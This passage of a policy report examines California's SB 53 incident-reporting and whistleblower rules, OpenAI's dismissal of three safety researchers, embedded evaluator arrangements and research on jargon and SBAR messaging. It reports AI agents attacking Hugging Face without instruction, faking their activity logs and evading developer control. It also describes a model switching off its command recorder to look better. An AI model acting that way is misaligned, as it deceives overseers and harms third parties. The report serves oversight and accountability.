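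The evaluator is probably a covered employee if her job includes testing for dangerous behaviour, but this is less clear if she only measures how well models write code. Even if she is covered, she may struggle to show that the messages pose a specific and substantial danger. She may find it easier to show that the company broke its own safety framework. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models that circumvent oversight inside the company. If the framework commits the company to investigating such behaviour and her manager tells her to ignore it, she can report a violation of the law without having to prove that the agents are dangerous.

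A product engineer who came across the same messages while using the server would probably not be a covered employee. She would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees in every industry. It covers reports to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. It would therefore protect her if she reported that the company ignored its framework, but not if she reported a danger that is legal. To recognize that the company had ignored its framework, she would have to know what the framework contains, and a product engineer may never have read it.

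A contractor has neither protection. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees. Otherwise, a contractor can report a critical safety incident as a member of the public, through the state portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. SB 53 also does not stop the company from ending the contractor's work.

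Staff at outside testing companies are in the same position as the contractor. Irregular's engineers, for example, were among the people best placed to notice the open internet connection in their clients' hacking tests.

### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the same definition to the Hugging Face attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm and found uncertainty in each part of the fourth. Nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so they may have deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to complete their task. The test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment, so OpenAI had arguably not designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about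 catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody.

Stronger evidence of deception emerged on 26 August, when METR published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state official had told legislators 16 days earlier that the attack fell below the threshold. The office later defended the law's narrow scope in general terms in a statement to Mission Local, so it is not clear whether anyone there reconsidered the question in light of the new evidence.

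The catastrophic risk condition is less clear-cut than the official's answer suggests. The definition covers three kinds of conduct, including unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the agents arguably did both. The remaining dispute is whether a break-in that did little damage shows that one causing $1 billion of damage has become materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it does, but someone who had read that about 700 agents joined in without anyone telling them to could reasonably conclude that it does.

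A duty to report might not have added much in this case. OpenAI announced its role the day after it discovered the link, and the state's form requires little more than a date and a summary. The form has no question about whether anyone at the company had seen similar behaviour before. Such a question would have brought the signs from May to light. Arnold and Llerena say a better law should let officials find out about earlier signs like these, among other things.

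### Narrow or broad?

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many reports could make the important ones easier to miss. If one in a thousand of the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched in July had contained unauthorised behaviour, a broad rule would have produced 141 reports from one company for state staff to read. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists how to sort incident information among the design choices California makes as it starts to apply the law.

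A narrow definition of covered employees should also make reports better informed, because, as LawAI notes, the people responsible for these risks are likely to be the best at judging them.

The argument for broad definitions is that early signs of a problem seldom fit narrow ones. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, without the kind of information a report is supposed to produce. They would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. The messages in the example could qualify as unexpected, and as a failure of the arrangement that should have kept the agents apart.

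SB 53 provides little legal certainty, although supporters of narrow definitions also cite certainty as a benefit. Its terms "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased" are open to argument. A rule to report every case in which a model under test enters another organisation's systems without permission would cover more incidents and be easier to apply.

Much of the conflict disappears if the reporting duty is light. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with details after the company has dealt with the problem, and periodic reports for less urgent events. Companies could combine and anonymise some of these reports, so that a developer that searches its records thoroughly does not look worse than one that never searches. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome duties.

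A broader definition of "covered employee" would protect more people who report concerns without requiring anyone to report. Trivial reports would probably increase somewhat, but an employee who complains to the Attorney General risks her career and is unlikely to do so over something minor. The concern about too many reports is therefore a much weaker argument against broadening "covered employee" than against broadening "critical safety incident". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

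### The same messages under other rules

| Rule | What it covers | Whom it protects or binds | Would the agents' messages alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Suspected violations of the law | Protects any employee, but not contractors | No, unless the company's handling of them broke the law |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California; reports due within 72 hours | Binds frontier developers | Probably not |
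| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Binds developers, including those of the most powerful general models | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law | Protects employees, contractors and some relatives | No, unless they reveal a breach |
| OECD definitions | "Incidents" that cause harm and "hazards" that could | Nobody; they are terms for describing events | Yes, as a hazard |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a specific danger | Would protect current and former employees and independent contractors | Perhaps, if the company ignored a specific danger |

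The EU defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the EU's definition has no equivalent of California's category for deception that has not yet harmed anyone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines by severity.

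The OECD's "hazard" is the term that fits the messages best, and it carries no duty to tell anybody.

Unlike California, New York has no special law for AI whistleblowers. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, though most of the other frameworks it compared do. However, according to LawAI, New York's general employment law already covers contractors, dangers that break no law, and significant harm to even one person. A contractor in New York who notices a dangerous model may therefore be better protected than one in California.

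### Enforcement and pending changes

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53's transparency rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million before passing the bill. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. LawAI thinks an employee's lawsuit for damages is more likely to deter retaliation.

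Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This wording fits the attack on Hugging Face but not the earlier message board, which involved no third party. Monitoring for an incident is also a weaker duty than reporting one.

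On 18 November, the state published proposals for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). Legislators would have to pass them.

Another bill, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close the gap for contractors across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

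*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that protection should not depend on whether a law has been broken. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Koch runs AIWI, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the letter describes the same limit the product engineer would face under section 1102.5.

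From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on reports from covered employees. These will provide the first official figures, in anonymised and aggregated form. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies did not report what they should have, or that events like the Hugging Face attack fell outside the definition.

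## Warnings to OpenAI executives and the dismissal of three safety researchers

Anonymous lines and whistleblower laws mainly help people whose concerns would not otherwise reach anyone with authority. In two disputes at OpenAI that became public in the autumn of 2026, the people who raised concerns already had access to senior leaders. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to work more closely with outside experts.

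### The e-mailed warnings

The New York Times revealed the e-mails on 29 September, in a report by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman that The Straits Times also published. The reporters had seen messages in which the employees raised their concern. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. According to the full text in the Indian newspaper DT Next, OpenAI then introduced no additional security protocols. That claim relies on the accounts of the employees, who spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to discuss sensitive matters publicly.

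OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. In these remarks he neither confirmed nor disputed the exchange. Having internal channels does not address the complaint, because the employees had reached the executives without any special channel.

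The Times disclosed that it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. The lawsuit is a reason for some caution about the article, but the main claim rests on messages that OpenAI could check against its own records. The article does not name the executives who replied. Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily decisions about security, but this does not establish who answered the e-mails.

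The employees did get an answer, so the headline's claim that OpenAI "ignored" them is not quite accurate. But OpenAI reportedly explained why the tests had to continue, not whether anyone was monitoring them properly. Under NASA's rules, a manager could at least classify a known danger as an accepted risk. If an OpenAI executive had written "we accept the risk of running these tests without monitors until June", somebody would have been responsible for the decision and had a date to reconsider it.

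The word "monitoring" may have caused confusion. OpenAI had tools that watched its research network, but it was not running chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the July attack. An executive who read only that the tests lacked proper monitoring might have concluded that the employees wanted more of the network monitoring OpenAI already had. A sentence like "Nobody is reading what the agents write during these tests" would have been harder to misunderstand. This is a guess, because the reporters paraphrased the e-mails and the employees may have been just as specific.

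### Two bug reports from outside

People outside OpenAI also had trouble getting a useful response. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, found a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed a user's entire chat history on a device an attacker had already compromised. They reported it to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, where the report languished, according to Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. He said they were all responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the group $500.

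The episode took less than a month, which is not very slow for a bug report. It is worrying that Wardle needed friends at OpenAI, because a researcher who knew nobody there would have had only the official route. Friends can also vouch for a report, whereas the staff who read bug bounty submissions may have to judge each one without knowing whether the sender is competent.

The security company Hacktron reached a senior person at OpenAI, who responded with annoyance. In July, Hacktron's researchers told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into its systems. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, said the flaw could have let them read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. A company may reasonably object to how somebody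 tested its defences, but it can raise that objection after its staff have dealt with the flaw.

### How the dismissals came about

The dispute with the three researchers grew out of concerns about how OpenAI and other companies might design future models. Researchers call how well people or software can follow a model's reasoning its "monitorability", which currently depends largely on the model's chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Such a model might be more capable and harder to supervise.

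Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face attack.

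On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

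The researchers published their open letter on 8 October. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. The table compares the two accounts and lists the evidence that would help settle each point.

| Disputed point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What would help to settle it? |
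|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had raised safety concerns and worked with outsiders; nobody gave them a written explanation | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information; raising concerns had nothing to do with it | The findings of the internal investigation |
| Korbak's contact with METR and Greenblatt | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the only reason | The policies in force that summer, and any surviving messages |
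| Balesni's proposal on model designs | He removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt | Only the general statement about sensitive information | The permission and the version he shared |
| The leak to The Information | All three deny it, and so does Greenblatt | The note of 9 October does not mention the leak | The reporters' source, which they are unlikely to reveal |
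| Wang's access to an executive's e-mail | She had it for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself | The mailbox records and her request to IT |

### What remains unknown

OpenAI wrote that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". If so, readers can't judge the company's case from the letter alone. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, a normal practice that also protects employees. But the three researchers had already discussed their cases publicly, and they say they never learned what information they had allegedly mishandled. Later in October, OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

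The researchers aren't certain of the reason either. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for his warnings about monitorability. Balesni at first said something similar, but after the Journal's report he wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

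Korbak called automatic message deletion a basic security practice, and it does limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But it also destroyed the best evidence of what he told Greenblatt, so neither he nor OpenAI can use the messages to show whether he revealed a secret.

Both sides may also be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule, and her employer can punish her more harshly because she has criticised it. Determining whether that happened here would require knowing how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules without criticising it. Courts face much the same question under California's frontier AI law, but that law does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

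### Rules written during the work

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe how staff can fall silent even when nobody forbids them to speak. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Korbak had to build trust with the outside investigators through frequent contact while the rules for that contact were still changing. If someone can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, their colleagues cannot tell permitted consultation from a breach.

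Suppose an evaluator asks an OpenAI researcher why an agent's written reasoning breaks off halfway through a transcript. The reason is that a new, secret design lets the model do part of its thinking without writing it down. The answer matters for safety, but it would also reveal something about the design. If a written rule forbids discussing model designs, the researcher can say, "I'm not allowed to discuss that, so please ask the head of research," and the evaluator can record that OpenAI withheld the answer. Without a rule, the researcher may fear that even this reply reveals too much, and she might say that she doesn't know. The evaluator might then assume that a fault in the recording software cut off the text.

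OpenAI replies that the policies were clear, and its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 gives this some support. The policy already listed the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, so an employee who knew this had reason to ask before discussing an investigation on Signal. But what counts as "unauthorised" is arguable when the company has told somebody to work closely with an outside group. Korbak also used OpenAI's own Slack to talk to Greenblatt, so he had an approved alternative, and the Journal's account does not explain why he needed a second channel.

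The mechanism explains Korbak's case best. It fits Balesni's less well, because he says he had permission and checked with his managers, which suggests he thought he knew the rules. It does not explain Wang's case at all, since that dispute concerns an executive's mailbox.

OpenAI also had good reason to protect its model designs. A competitor who learned how a new design works could copy it without paying for the research, and each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable, but the dispute was unusually hard because the secret and the safety concern were both about the design. Someone who fears that a new design will hide a model's reasoning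 can hardly explain the danger to an outsider without describing the design.

Wang warned that colleagues might become too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. OpenAI's research leaders, who also have an interest in the matter, wrote that safety debates there were often "spirited and highly critical". Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the pace of AI development, so open disagreement was common then, but the petition is not evidence of the mood in October.

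The fear could spread even if the dismissals were justified. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid outsiders altogether to be safe. They may also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing anyone's case by publishing examples of what staff may and may not tell an evaluator, and by naming someone to ask when they are unsure.

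### New rules for talking to evaluators

The researchers had addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. None appears to have answered publicly by late November, and the researchers do not appear to have sued. California sued OpenAI that month. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. The two employees' e-mails could become public if the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal messages.

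The letter also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes the arrangements for four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access to its systems, documents and staff.

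Anthropic had announced its own arrangement with METR a month earlier. The comparison below draws on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it draws on the terms for Apollo that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
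|---|---|---|
| Size of the team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Whom may they talk to? | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
| What if another employee approaches them? | No special rule reported | They must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
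| May they publish what staff tell them? | Yes, apart from redactions | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What may the company remove? | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI's rules should help an approved employee, who now knows that she may talk to Apollo. They make it harder for anyone else to raise a worry about a model, because an employee who isn't on the list cannot have a substantive conversation with an assessor without OpenAI finding out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack. An assessor with Slack access could have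 noticed a thread about odd agent behaviour even if nobody thought to mention it.

The rule on confirming what staff say reasonably gives OpenAI a chance to correct statements that are mistaken or out of date. If the company refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But OpenAI also learns from a request for confirmation that somebody has talked. If Apollo has interviewed only five people about a training run, the company could probably guess who it was.

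OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The three researchers think the terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

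Anthropic offers more open terms, but only to METR. Other evaluators get more restrictive terms, and those on the lowest of its three levels need permission to publish. Anthropic also puts model designs off limits, the subject that worried the three researchers. The difference is that Anthropic's staff can read this exception before they talk to anyone.

Even a clear exception can be broad. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, a broader right than the one in the table. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence they had to leave out. Readers must take those conclusions largely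 on trust, but they know how much evidence is missing.

### An escalation route for evaluators

An evaluator inside a company may find something too urgent to wait for a public report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a three-level route for reporting it.

She would start with a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the evaluators' findings and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As these assessments mature, a government body should hear about particularly serious or unresolved concerns that the company's governance has failed to address. The company would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress.

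The first level might have achieved little for the e-mailed warnings, because top executives had already heard the concern and responded. But at the second level, an evaluator who saw that tests were running without chain-of-thought monitors could have told the board committee, whose members did not have to meet the release date. The paper also recommends that evaluators check whether staff properly review and escalate alerts from a company's monitors. An evaluator doing this in June might have asked what happened to the alert about the message board.

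An evaluator also risks less than an employee by speaking up, because the company cannot fire her. But it can decline to renew the arrangement, and that worry influenced how METR drafted its report on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose settling the evaluators' access, independence and legal protection before the work begins, and giving the company only a narrow right to redact.

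A company that adopts this route would still have to decide when a concern counts as "unresolved". Suppose an evaluator reports on Monday that a test is running without monitors, and the senior employee promises to look into it. The test could run unmonitored until it ends on Friday, and the board might not hear about it until its next quarterly meeting, even though the evaluator followed the procedure. A deadline would help, such as sending the matter to the board committee if the company has neither fixed the problem nor paused the test within 48 hours.

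Government reporting channels are the least developed. California's Office of Emergency Services judged that the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold, and an evaluator who reported a similar finding to the office might get the same answer. The office would need the expertise to assess such a finding and some power to act on it before anyone is hurt.

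## What studies show about jargon, rank and standard phrases

Most of the cases so far combined unfamiliar words, differences in rank and schedule pressure, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Researchers can sometimes change one of these and keep the rest the same, but they have done so mainly with members of the public, students and hospital staff. Their results apply to AI companies only as far as these people resemble an evaluator writing to an executive.

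### Does it help to define a term?

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) tested whether definitions make a technical text easier to read. In the study, 650 American adults from an online panel read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the others read versions in simpler words. Some participants could hover over an underlined term to see a definition, which used the same wording as the simple version.

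On a seven-point scale of how easy the text felt to read, participants gave an average rating of 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Defining the jargon made no measurable difference. People who found the text harder were more inclined to argue with it, and those who argued more thought the technologies riskier and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues think readers blame the subject for the effort of reading about it.

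It is unclear whether an executive who struggles through a warning about "self-exfiltration" would dismiss it or think the model more dangerous. By making text harder to read and people more resistant, jargon changed people's views of risk and their support by only about a tenth of a point on seven-point scales.

The result on definitions is weaker than it looks. Participants had to seek the definitions out, and some may not have. The scale measured whether the terms felt familiar, and reading a definition once does not make a word familiar. Most importantly, Bullock and colleagues did not measure comprehension, which is what matters in an urgent report. Someone who reads "self-exfiltration, meaning that the model copied its own weights off our machines" may find the sentence clumsy and still understand it.

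*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) found that jargon also made people less willing to engage with science. The paper has the same four authors and also reports 650 participants, so it probably draws on the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation. According to Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*, people who read the jargon concluded that they were not good at the subject. An on-call engineer who concluded that they were not good at alignment might leave a worrying alert for somebody else.

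Bullock later worked on a University of Florida study of corporate language. She said jargon "might actually be impeding that information flow across teams", according to the online article *The Thing People Do At Work To Look Highly Intelligent*.

In Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, Shulman said that defining terms is not enough for the public but that jargon is appropriate among scientists. Many readers at an AI company fall between those two groups. Alignment researchers can save time by writing "reward hacking" to each other, but a company lawyer is closer to Bullock's participants, as is a security engineer when the subject is a model's motives.

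Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) warn in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* that plain wording might lead readers to overestimate how well they understand a subject and to think less of the author's expertise. An executive who reads "the model hid its commands from us" may feel able to decide what to do without calling the person who found the problem. The writer can guard against this by saying what she doesn't know and who could find out.

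### Rank and the choice of words

Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) studied why people use jargon when a simpler word would do. They compared the titles of 64,000 dissertations and found more jargon in those from lower-status universities. This could reflect differences in what the universities teach, so they also ran experiments that assigned participants lower or higher status. Lower status led people to use more jargon, even in live conversation. The lower-status participants worried more about how the audience would judge them and less about being clear.

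In a follow-up paper, *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use*, Galinsky, Brown and Anicich (2024) examined the titles of conference posters. The status of an academic's institution and her rank among her co-authors each predicted how much jargon she used. Matthew Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's research digest, cautions that researchers don't yet know how far the effect applies to everyday talk, or whether jargon convinces an audience of the speaker's status.

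Jargon may work against low-status people. Brown told Columbia Business School that, in other research by the group, audiences were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person used them. If a junior evaluator wrote to a vice-president, her position would push her towards technical words and make her reader quicker to discount them. Speaking in person would not necessarily help, given the result for live conversations.

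Brown and colleagues define jargon more narrowly than most people do, as specialist expressions that replace more widely understood ones, and they distinguish it from technical language. Their findings therefore apply to an evaluator who writes "anomalous egress from the eval env" when she could have written "the test machine connected to the internet". They apply less to a term like "self-exfiltration", which has no equally precise everyday equivalent.

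### What employees keep to themselves

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, reports interviews with 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. Some of the others could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems in the organisation. If AI staff are similar, they will tell a manager "this test has a bug" more readily than "we run too many tests that nobody is watching".

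The most common forbidden subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 people mentioned. Fourteen mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, or ideas for improving it. One man at a non-profit told the interviewers, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". The table lists the fears and beliefs behind the silence. The interviews did not test the suggested remedies.

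| Why people stayed silent | People out of 40 | What a company might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 | Anonymous reports |
| It could damage a relationship they relied on | 11 | A route that avoids the manager |
| It would make no difference | 10 | A reply that explains what was decided and why |
| They might lose their job or a promotion | 9 | Protection against retaliation |
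| It could hurt or embarrass somebody else | 8 | Reviews that do not assign blame |

Laws and policies against retaliation address the fourth reason most directly. They do much less for someone who fears that colleagues will stop inviting her to meetings, which is similar to the "subtle" consequences one AI employee described in AIWI's survey. But the difference between 12 people and 9 is too small to show which fear is more common in general. The participants were also fairly young, came from one university and were recalling past events, and they were not talking specifically about dangers to the public.

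Most of those who had kept quiet believed that their colleagues knew about the same problem and were just as uneasy about raising it. An executive may therefore hear nothing about a problem that everyone around them knows about.

A later project by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan combined a laboratory experiment with two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that feeling powerless contributed to silence, but less so when supervisors were open to hearing concerns. Because the project included an experiment, it is stronger evidence about causes than the 40 interviews.

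### SBAR, a fixed order for urgent messages

A nurse who phones a doctor at night has much the same problem as an evaluator. She has seen the patient, but the doctor has the authority to change the treatment. Many hospitals teach nurses to organise such calls into situation, background, assessment and recommendation (SBAR). The US Navy created the format for its nuclear submarines, and the American healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente adapted it for nurses, according to *SBAR, Communication, and Patient Safety*.

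The messages below are invented. The second one concerns the model from the first section that switched off its own records.

| Part | A nurse to a doctor | An evaluator to the head of research |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "Mrs Jones is short of breath and getting worse." | "Last night a model switched off the program that records its commands. It starts another test at 6 p.m. today." |
| Background | "She had a hip operation two days ago." | "We rely on that record to check what the model does. It wrote that a shorter record would look better." |
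| Assessment | "I think she may have a blood clot in her lung." | "I think it was hiding failed attempts. I don't know whether it has done this before." |
| Recommendation | "Please come and see her now." | "Please postpone the 6 p.m. test until we have checked the earlier runs. If that isn't your decision, who can make it?" |

An SBAR message opens with the problem, whereas the slide about Columbia's foam had its most important fact near the bottom. The last two parts, assessment and recommendation, also give a junior person a reason to state her opinion and ask for something, because the message would be incomplete without them. But SBAR sets only the order of the parts, so an evaluator could still fill all four with terms the head of research has never heard.

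De Meester and colleagues trained nurses on 16 hospital wards in Belgium to use SBAR when a patient's condition worsened. *SBAR improves nurse-physician communication and reduces unexpected death* (2013) compared ten months before the training with ten months after it, and reported that unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions. Unplanned admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000, which is what one would expect if nurses were persuading doctors to act sooner.

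These rates are based on few deaths. If the 37,239 admissions were divided about evenly between the two periods, there were roughly 18 unexpected deaths before the training and 6 after it. The number of calls to the cardiac arrest team did not change. Even after the training, only 35 percent of serious-event records contained all four parts of SBAR, up from 4 percent.

A before-and-after study also cannot separate the effect of the training from the effects of anything else that changed. A hospital may hire more nurses or admit healthier patients over the same period. It may also introduce SBAR after an unusually bad year, in which case deaths would probably have fallen anyway. In this study, the doctors took a course in critical thinking, which might have made them better at responding to calls. A comparison with similar wards that had no training over the same months would have ruled out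 some of these explanations.

*Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies, most of them before-and-after comparisons. Five found statistically significant improvements for patients and four others described improvements, but the review rated the quality of the evidence as low. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* (2025), a report from the US government health agency AHRQ that covers how clinicians hand patients over to each other, reached the same judgement.

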